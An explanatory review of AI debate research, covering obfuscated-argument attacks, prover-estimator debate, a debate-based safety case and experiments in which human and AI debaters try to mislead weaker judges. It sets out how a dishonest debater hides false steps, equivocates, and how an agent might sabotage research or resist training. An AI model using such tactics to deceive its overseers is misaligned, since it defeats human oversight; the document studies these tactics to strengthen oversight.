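A dishonest debater can make a false step as hard to find as they like, as an example from formal logic shows. To argue for a false statement F, they choose a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then claim that A is true and that if A, then F. In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so the second claim is false if A is true. Otherwise, the first claim is false.

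The debater then supports each claim with another uncertain statement, B for the first and C for the second:

- 1.1: If B, then A.
- 1.2: If claim 1.1 is true, then A.
- 2.1: If C, then "if A, then F".
- 2.2: If claim 2.1 is true, then "if A, then F".

| A | Other statement | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |

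If A, B and C are independent and each has an even chance of being true, all four claims are equally likely to be the false one. After ten such divisions, the argument has 1,024 steps and still only one is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a less than 0.1 per cent chance of finding the false one.

The same method works in ordinary language. The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were correct and has about an even chance of being true if it isn't. The sub-claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say and help to prove the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough convenient falsehoods to prove the answer easily.

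As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments could be made for all the physics questions they had been studying. Their examples concern the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. This was mostly the team's own assessment. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, a team member replied that they had not tested this systematically. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater can already exploit ambiguity and deliberately misread the opponent.

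An argument's length does not show whether it is obfuscated. When the team wrote out honest arguments for comparison, these also reached around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The commenter who asked about other experts also suggested a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The team member agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough. The honest debater may suspect the argument only because the approach feels messy to someone who has worked through many physics problems, and a layperson cannot check that.

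### What limited debaters can establish

A debater with unlimited computing power could factor RSA-2048 and point to the false claim. The PSPACE and NEXP results rely on such debaters. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters could represent a problem cleverly enough to find flaws in arguments far too long to read. They now think that hope was too optimistic.

They put the limit at the much smaller class MA when the debaters have only polynomial time. In effect, the judge can then trust a conclusion only if the debaters could have written out and checked the whole argument.

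A long argument can still be trustworthy if many steps would have to be false for its conclusion to fail. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the conclusion fails only if at least 100 of them are false. Checking 30 steps at random would miss every false step at most about 4 per cent of the time. If one false step is enough to make the conclusion fail, the same number of checks would miss it 97 per cent of the time.

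This excludes much of what experts know. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts can be justifiably 90 per cent confident in many answers that they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. They use concepts that make the reasoning much shorter, and may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than an argument they could write down.

### Writing out the whole argument

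Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by dropping recursion. A debater has to write out the complete argument, so the opponent can check its steps and point out a false one. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes.

In the RSA-2048 debate, the dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are far too many to list. But honest debaters also have to write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a debater who has written a large change to a computer program and would need to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, the debater would have to defend only the part the opponent attacked. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies doubly-efficient protocols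 that use one expert instead of two.

### A prover and an estimator

Prover-estimator debate keeps recursion but no longer requires the honest debater to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely each answer is. Alice gets a small initial reward that is larger, on average, the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
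2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into sub-claims that are supposed to settle it.
3. Bob states probabilities for the sub-claims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
4. These probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
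5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and they return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors because it has none below X and none above X. Bob is sure that it has one, so he gives her conclusion a probability of 0. He gives each sub-claim a probability of 50 per cent and adds that exactly one of them is true. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4.

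She now has to choose a sub-claim and say whether Bob's 50 per cent is too high or too low. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.5 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.5 when it is false. She doesn't know which it is, so on average she gains nothing. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have had to guess where the flaw was.

The paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can state probabilities that she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. He needs somewhat more computing power than she does. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely and corrects him wherever Alice could detect an error. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, so training would have to find him in some other way.

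### Arguments that survive small errors

Bob could also use his freedom to doubt everything against a correct argument, by lowering the probability of each sub-claim slightly. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are stable, which means that small errors in the sub-claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, a ρ-stable argument satisfies:

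probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose eight out of twelve studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that more than half of them do. Her claim would still hold if one of the eight were wrong, but not if two were. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, her claim has at most a 20 per cent chance of failing, so ρ is 4. With the same error rate per step, an argument that needs all twelve of its steps can have up to a 60 per cent chance of failing, so ρ is 12. Mathematical proofs tend to need every step.

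If Alice's argument is stable and she can answer every sub-claim correctly, she can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does, where d is the depth of the debate. Bob can understate his probabilities for a while, but eventually he has to correct them or face a human judgement. Because the possible rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, he then loses more than he gained earlier.

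If Alice often gives wrong answers, a suitable Bob can keep her average reward below this level, even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. An honest Alice may therefore lose her reward if her argument is unstable, but instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice. Alice can make an argument stable by combining many independent pieces of evidence, as in the drug example. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check.

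The main result about training assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob responds to it. At an equilibrium of that game, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 95 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. But with ρ = 4 and a depth of five, the theorem requires stability to hold on all but about one question in 400,000, and Alice must be able to answer every sub-claim on all but the same fraction of questions.

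The computation Bob needs is another obstacle. The proof's bound on it grows roughly eightfold with each additional sub-claim in a round, so twelve sub-claims multiply it by about 69 billion. Alice would have to use far fewer sub-claims per round.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum. Barnes replied that the technical work impressed her but should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. An early attempt to train language models with the protocol on long multiple-choice reasoning questions failed. The researchers did not think a lack of scale fully explained the failure, and they blamed a mismatch between the theoretical guarantees and the way such models learn.

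### What a safety case still has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by producing false results. Prover-estimator debate would train the agent to be honest, and this training would continue while the company used the agent. The agent would work in an isolated data centre, where serious harm would require many bad actions.

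Several assumptions remain:

- The agent does not avoid successful strategies during training to prevent training from reinforcing them. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out.
- Small errors in the probabilities do not change the outcome. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know what evidence would support this.
- Human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. Random mistakes should cancel out over training, but systematic ones would not. The model that imitates the human judges also has to be accurate.

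Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgements to be among the hardest of these to secure, and they don't think the overall argument is strong with current techniques.

Nobody can compare the agent's answers with the truth, so the sketch compares them with the output of an imaginary process that works through every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge to decide each final sub-claim. Running this process would take far too much computation, and debate is supposed to give nearly the same answers with much less. Obfuscated arguments can make the debate's answer differ from the full process's, whereas equivocation can make the full process itself give the wrong answer.

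### Sub-claims that change their meaning

A debater could define a term differently in different sub-claims. Judges who see only the final sub-claims might accept each one without noticing that they don't fit together. According to Buhl and colleagues, cross-examination prevents this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

The iceberg argument shows why. Suppose Alice claims that the tub overflows, and supports this with two sub-claims, that the iceberg's displacement increases and that the tub overflows if the displacement increases. Bob knows that the tub doesn't overflow, so he gives the same probabilities as for RSA-2048. He assigns 0 to the conclusion and 50 per cent to each sub-claim, and says that exactly one of the sub-claims is true.

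Alice can choose either sub-claim and say that 50 per cent is too low for it. A judge who sees only the first may accept it by thinking of the ice, which has sunk lower, while a judge who sees only the second may accept it by thinking of the total displacement.

| Alice's argument | Gain if the judge accepts the chosen sub-claim | Loss if the judge rejects it | How often the judge accepts it | Average gain |
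|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Half of the time | 0 |
| Iceberg | 0.5 | 0.5 | Always, if the judge reads it as Alice hopes | 0.5 |

Bob can't avoid the problem by giving both sub-claims a probability of 100 per cent. Together they would then imply that the tub overflows. That would contradict the probability of 0 he gave it earlier, and Alice would gain from the inconsistency.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that every sub-claim has one correct answer and that human judges give that answer at the last step. Here, the judges' two answers together imply that the tub overflows, and the protocol rewards Alice for agreeing with those answers.

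One rule in the protocol resembles cross-examination. In the last round, Alice must supply the basic facts for the human judgement without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adapt them to the sub-claim she is defending. This keeps her facts consistent, but the judge may still read one phrase in two ways.

The other protocols also assume that statements have fixed meanings. Doubly-efficient debate models human judgement as a black box that returns an answer to a definite question. *Debate is efficient with your time* counts how much of a debate a judge has to read to compute a Boolean function. Neither analysis covers a sentence that is true when read in isolation but false in the sense the argument needs.

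Buhl and colleagues list as an open problem how to combine cross-examination's penalty for inconsistency with protection against obfuscated arguments. Perhaps Bob could question a copy of Alice before he states his probabilities. If the copy said that "displacement" meant only the ice, Bob could give the first sub-claim 100 per cent and the second 0. The judge would also have to see the copy's definition, or Alice could still benefit from the other reading. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the related open problem of whether the estimator could block questions to the human judge that exploit systematic biases.

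## Experiments in which the judge cannot read the source text

Only experiments can show how well real judges do. In one common design, the debaters read a long story, and the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote.

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, with four possible answers per question. Crowd workers wrote the questions after reading a whole text. Other workers then tried to answer them, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the text. For debates, researchers choose questions that everyone with unlimited time got right and most people with 45 seconds got wrong. They keep the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers found most tempting.

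The experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues use only science-fiction stories, which average about 28,000 characters long in the first experiment. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge rarely helps the judge. In 91 per cent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

Because the judge cannot read the story, a dishonest debater could make up a different one in which the wrong answer is true. Verified quotations limit how much the debater can invent. Michael and colleagues highlight passages that come directly from the story. Khan and colleagues use software to compare each quotation with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and mark exact matches as verified. They tell the judge not to trust any other quotation.

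### Human debaters

The first experiments found that debate did not help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text were no better at choosing the correct answer after reading both arguments. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

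According to Michael and colleagues, the judges in both experiments could look at the text for 90 seconds and may have learned as much from skimming it as from the arguments. The debaters also had little reason to avoid weak claims, because the debate ended after at most one rebuttal.

Michael and colleagues hid the story's text completely from the judge, who could question the debaters between turns and decide when to end the debate. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and one master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quoted from the story, so the two debaters together could quote at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story per round.

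Judges chose the correct answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time.

The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The team added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so the judges and experts in debate and consultancy were not quite the same. The difference remained barely significant after the team adjusted for differences between judges.

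When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated itself. In debates, 35 per cent of the material it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3 per cent for people. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant was dishonest and 74 per cent of the time when it was honest.

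### AI debaters selected for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by making them more persuasive. In their main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Consultants had 300 words, so that both methods gave the judge the same amount to read.

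The team recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. They made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The first two rows of the table show the results from Michael and colleagues, and the last two show those from Khan and colleagues.

| Experts | Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
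| GPT-4 | People | 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the questions and rules differed. But in the last two rows, both human and AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy or the question alone. Human judges could also tell when to trust their own verdicts. In ordinary debates, they were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were correct.

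In some debates, human judges could ask the debaters questions after each round, but this did not improve accuracy. That is discouraging, because asking what someone means is the obvious response to an ambiguous claim. However, these debaters had read everything said so far, so the result does not show whether it would help to question a saved copy of a debater that had not.

Khan and colleagues also held a tournament between 20 versions of the AI debaters. Debaters did better when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. Debates between more persuasive debaters also led to more accurate verdicts. In consultancy, selecting for persuasiveness made verdicts less accurate, because it helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones.

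The advantage of truth may depend on the setting. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations in which language models tried to persuade people. When people were unsure of their initial answer, true and false positions were equally persuasive. Judges who have not read the story start out just as unsure, so the truth may have an advantage only if they also hear from a debater on the other side or see verified quotations.

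### What a quotation leaves open

Verification shows that certain words appear in the story. The judge still has to work out who says them, what they refer to and whether they support the answer.

In one debate from Khan and colleagues, the question was what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul and the narrator tell each other why they have come to Earth. One is researching humans as a source of meat, and the other is scouting for places to bring thrill-seeking tourists. The honest debater quoted the line about meat, but the line does not name its speaker, and the debaters disagreed about who said it. A few lines later, Paul complains that the tourists' entertainment could spoil a lot of good meat. Quoting that complaint would have settled the dispute, but the honest debater kept repeating the first quotation, and the judge chose the wrong answer.

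A similar problem arises in a debate from Michael and colleagues about whether the character Perat trusts a woman named Evelyn. One quotation describes "the woman" lifting a gun. The dishonest debater says she is Evelyn, acting under Perat's influence, and the honest debater says she is another prisoner. Both could quote the sentence accurately because the words fit either woman. The claim that she is Evelyn is apparently the deliberate lie that made the honest debater lose.

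A quotation can also be clear and still support either answer. Michael and colleagues used one question about a spy story in all four of their settings. In the story, a Russian agent called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans in Stockholm. The question is whether he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, which is the correct answer, or to have them cause trouble for the Americans. Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

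| Setting | How the experts used the evidence | Judge's final probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate | The honest debater showed that Pashkov planted the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car | 99% |
| Human consultancy | The dishonest consultant relied on Pashkov's remark and did not mention the planted invoice | 40% |
| AI debate | Both debaters quoted the remark and the invoice in support of their own answers | 65% |
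| AI consultancy | The honest consultant explained Pashkov's wider plan | 99% |

The AI debaters kept repeating their arguments. The dishonest debater argued that framing the Cubans added to the trouble near the United States, and the honest debater never pointed out that the framing took place in Sweden. The judge had the decisive evidence but little help interpreting it.

### Words that change meaning in the answer

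In the examples so far, each debater mostly keeps to one reading of the story. Equivocation is more likely when a debater stretches the meaning of an answer to fit the evidence.

In a consultancy from Khan and colleagues, the question is why Conners is upset with his colleague Bridges. The consultant defends the wrong answer, that a senator "chewed out" Conners because of something Bridges did. The consultant quotes Conners scolding Bridges for getting a senator's secretary drunk. The quote shows that the matter involved a senator's office, but the consultant treats it as if the senator had reprimanded Conners. The judge objects that "chewed out" would require the senator to have confronted or contacted him. The consultant admits that the text describes no such confrontation, and the judge chooses the correct answer with 85 per cent confidence.

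The judge made the phrase specific enough to test, as cross-examination is meant to do. But any English speaker knows what it means to be chewed out, whereas a judge who does not know physics would find it harder to say what an increase in "the iceberg's displacement" requires.

The clearest case of shifting meaning comes from Michael and colleagues. One question is about the "primary benefit" of becoming a changeling, a person whose body doctors have adapted to another planet. The correct answer is efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. The consultant defends "superhuman powers", using "primary" in two senses. In one, the primary benefit is what matters most to the main character, who wants revenge on a company. In the other, it is what has to come first, because changelings need their powers before they can be useful workers.

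The judge replied that the question was about changelings in general and that the argument was turning into semantics. But by then the judge had given the correct answer a probability of 90 per cent because of a longer quotation. The consultant had quoted a phrase about the advantages of changeling bodies. The judge asked several times to see the text that followed, which says that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling, so a law allowed convicts to shorten their sentences by becoming one. The consultant needed eight speeches to reveal all of this.

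The judge could have used saved copies to learn which sense of "primary" the consultant meant, but would have needed more of the story to determine who "the woman" with the gun was.

### How often judges were misled

Michael and colleagues examined every human debate in which the judge was wrong and labelled the causes, often more than one per debate. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates.

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts | Number of debates |
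|---|---|---|
| Honest debater did not use important evidence | 46% | 11 |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
| Dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition | 29% | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Judge misread or misinterpreted the question | 17% | 4 |
| Question depended on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 2 |

Only two mistakes clearly involved a dispute over meaning, so equivocation does not seem to have been a major cause of error. But the table leaves out debates that the judge decided correctly, so it does not show how often debaters equivocated. Some equivocations may also be counted under other labels, such as appeals to false intuitions. Michael and colleagues add that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. They also did not see obfuscated arguments become a significant problem, but their debaters were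 arguing about short stories and could support their claims with quotations.

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were wrong in 12 per cent of debates and 22 per cent of consultancies. In 67 per cent of the debates they misjudged, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 26 per cent, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting. The researchers attributed only 2 per cent to an invalid leap of logic by the judge. They had no separate label for disputes over meaning.

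### Finding evidence or evaluating arguments

These errors suggest one reason debate helps. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that refutes their answer, but in a debate an honest opponent can quote it. Debate could therefore make judges more accurate by showing them that evidence, even if it didn't make them better at evaluating arguments.

Khan and colleagues tested part of this explanation with an AI judge. The debaters could only quote the story in one version, only argue in another, and do both in a third. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made it easier to defend the wrong answer. Human judges also seem to have depended on quotations, since 81 per cent of survey respondents said they mostly relied on them.

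Further exchanges between the debaters added little. The AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate as the debate went on. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise found that judges did as well after one turn as after two.

The amount of evidence cannot be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were more accurate after debates, even though debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average and human consultants revealed 5.8 per cent. Debaters may have revealed more useful passages. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges may also have trusted a claim more when a well-informed opponent could not refute it. If the second explanation is right, there is more reason to expect debate to help with ambiguous language. In the iceberg debate, the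 judge can read every word of the argument and still not notice that "displacement" has changed its meaning, so revealing more text would not necessarily help.

The advantage of debate shrinks or disappears when the judge has access to the same material as the debaters. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, even 90 seconds with the text may have been enough to remove the advantage. Khan and colleagues also tried debates on standard benchmarks, with nothing hidden from the judge. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best non-debate method on nine of ten benchmarks. GPT-4 debaters did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either. The researchers suspected Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing the arguments.

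## Experiments on technical questions

When the judge can read everything the debaters can, a debate can help only by making the judge better at solving problems that are too hard to solve alone. Researchers have tested whether it does with programming problems, logic puzzles and science questions, and the results are less consistent than those for stories.

### Weak AI judges in mathematics, coding and logic

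Kenton and colleagues ran an early large-scale test in 2024. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, defended opposite answers for three rounds before AI judges of varying ability. Five of the nine question sets were text-only and gave the judge the same information as the debaters. These sets covered mathematics, coding, logic, science and general knowledge.

On these five sets, judges did better with debate than with consultancy. The comparison with answering directly depended on the judge:

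| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering directly |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues think GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges, because Gemma is probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 is no weaker than the debaters. If they are right, debate gave weak judges little or no benefit.

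In open consultancy, the expert chose the correct answer for 84 per cent of these questions, and judges tended to accept the expert's answer whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting correct ones, so the opponent did not raise overall accuracy. A judge who always agreed with the expert would be right on 84 per cent of the questions but would never catch a mistake.

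Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges did poorly in part because developers train language models to answer questions, not to judge debates. Developers had also trained the debaters to be honest, which may have handicapped whichever copy had to defend the wrong answer, since a debater trained this way may not be very good at equivocating.

### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) lets debaters choose their positions instead of assigning them. One debater, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. The other, the critic, agrees or disagrees with that solution. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The main baseline is open consultancy, which is the same setup without the critic. Consultancy is a fairer baseline here than in most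 earlier experiments because nobody has to defend an answer they believe is wrong.

The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. In the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the hidden solution exactly.

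They scored the judges with macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge who nearly always gives the same verdict. For each of the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "wrong", they calculated an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "correct", a hit is a correct solution that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong solution that the judge accepts, and a miss is a correct solution that the judge rejects. The score for "wrong" works the same way with the verdicts swapped. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

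Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are correct. One judge accepts all 100. Another rejects 20 of the 30 wrong solutions but also five correct ones.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 for "correct" | F1 for "wrong" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70% | 82% | 0% | 41% |
| Rejects 20 wrong and 5 correct solutions | 85% | 90% | 73% | 81% |

The first judge's accuracy looks respectable, but macro-F1 shows that this judge has no ability to detect errors.

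Debate produced a macro-F1 7 to 16 percentage points higher than consultancy did in three of the five debater-judge pairings, and made no significant difference in the other two. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
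|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Giving the judge simpler instructions halved the gain in the first pairing because the judge did better in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller gain more reliable.

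In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. If the verdicts were used to train the proposer, accepting a wrong solution would be the more harmful mistake, since it would reward flawed reasoning. On the programming problems, the researchers also tested a second consultant in place of the critic. This did not close the gap, so the critic's benefit did not come only from giving the judge more material produced with more computing power.

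### Checking a claim or summarising it

In the successful pairings, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. Among the others, the critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the weaker Qwen pairing. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so being better at checking than producing does not alone predict whether debate will help.

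In the successful pairings, the judges also treated the critic's objections as claims to check and worked through the problem themselves. The other judges mostly summarised what the debaters had claimed. The gpt-oss judge checked less than half as often when a critic took part as when only the proposer argued.

Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether a careful judge would benefit from a mediocre critic, or a careless judge from an excellent one. The programming checks used a sample of about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict.

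A judge who only summarises would probably also be easy to fool with an ambiguous phrase, because the summary would repeat the phrase without settling what it means. Checking was relatively easy in these experiments because a critic could name an input for which a program gave the wrong output, or point to a grid that did not fit the proposer's rule. The judge could then test the objection without trusting either debater. In the iceberg debate, an honest debater could offer a similar test by asking the judge to add up the volumes of ice and air under water, but the judge would first need to understand why their total matters.

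Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. In 94 to 99 per cent of cases in the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. A shorter procedure could therefore have one model propose a solution, another criticise it once, and the judge decide.

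This conclusion may not extend to equivocation, because a judge who saw only the opening statements of the iceberg debate would see no change of meaning. A proposer who has submitted a program cannot reinterpret it after hearing the criticism.

Transcripts of debates on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, revealed tasks whose written descriptions did not match the tests that decided whether a program was correct. Two honest debaters might disagree about such a task because one followed the description and the other anticipated the tests. The researchers used these debates to compile a revised set of problems.

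### Lay judges and unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as AI models. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as artificially produced organs and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and later concluded that such flights were not viable.

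Participants first said what they believed about the development in general, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again. The debaters wrote at the same time, for three rounds of at most 100 words each. Each participant took part in only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

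The study included 507 people, but the main result comes from the 92 who read a debate alone and then answered the same question again.

| What participants did | People | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

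The increase in correct answers after the debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, is statistically significant (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people changed from the wrong statement to the right one, and four changed the other way. In consultancy, 16 people corrected their answer and 18 switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The consultant nevertheless raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than the debate did.

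The result is stronger evidence that debate corrects mistakes than that it makes lay judges reliable. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished with 53 correct answers out of 92. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about 9 per cent of the time. Accuracy among people who started with a false general belief rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, so most were still wrong. The benefit may carry over to related questions, but accuracy on those was 58.4 per cent, which was not significantly above chance.

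Verdicts given with high confidence after the debate were more often correct. Among people who read debates alone or before discussing them with others, 61.3 per cent of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 75. A supervisor could therefore keep the confident verdicts and examine the remaining questions another way.

### A rule that restrained ambiguity

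Carro and colleagues required every debater to follow one coherent line of argument. In the supersonic debate, the honest debater had to reason throughout from the claim that people have built aircraft that fly at or above the speed of sound, and the dishonest debater from the claim that nobody has built one that does so reliably. Neither could assume the other's claim.

The researchers introduced this rule partly to prevent debaters from exploiting linguistic ambiguity. They worried that models trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position and express it in different words. The dishonest debater in the iceberg debate never gives up the wrong answer in this way, but the rule makes it harder both to do so and to exploit ambiguity.

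For example, "not viable" could mean that no aircraft could make the journey reliably or that airlines could not make money from it. Without the rule, a dishonest debater could use the first meaning to deny that there was a market, then switch to the second when the opponent mentioned Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. With the rule, the debater had to insist that the technology did not work. In the published opening of this debate, the dishonest debater argues that nobody can ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". The honest debater can answer that Concorde carried passengers.

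Carro and colleagues therefore measured the rise in human accuracy under a rule that limited this kind of evasion. They did not run the same debates without the rule, so nobody knows how much of the gain would remain if debaters could change their position freely. The rule may also have made the dishonest side easier to refute by forcing it to defend a broad falsehood as well as a narrow one.

The rule also constrains debaters less than cross-examination does, because a debater committed to a general position can still use an ambiguous word in ways compatible with that position. The rule also requires someone to write down both general positions before the debate starts, which would be difficult for a question nobody understands well.

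### AI judges on the same statements

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models. Unlike the human judges, most of the models could already answer many of the questions without the debates.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
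| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |

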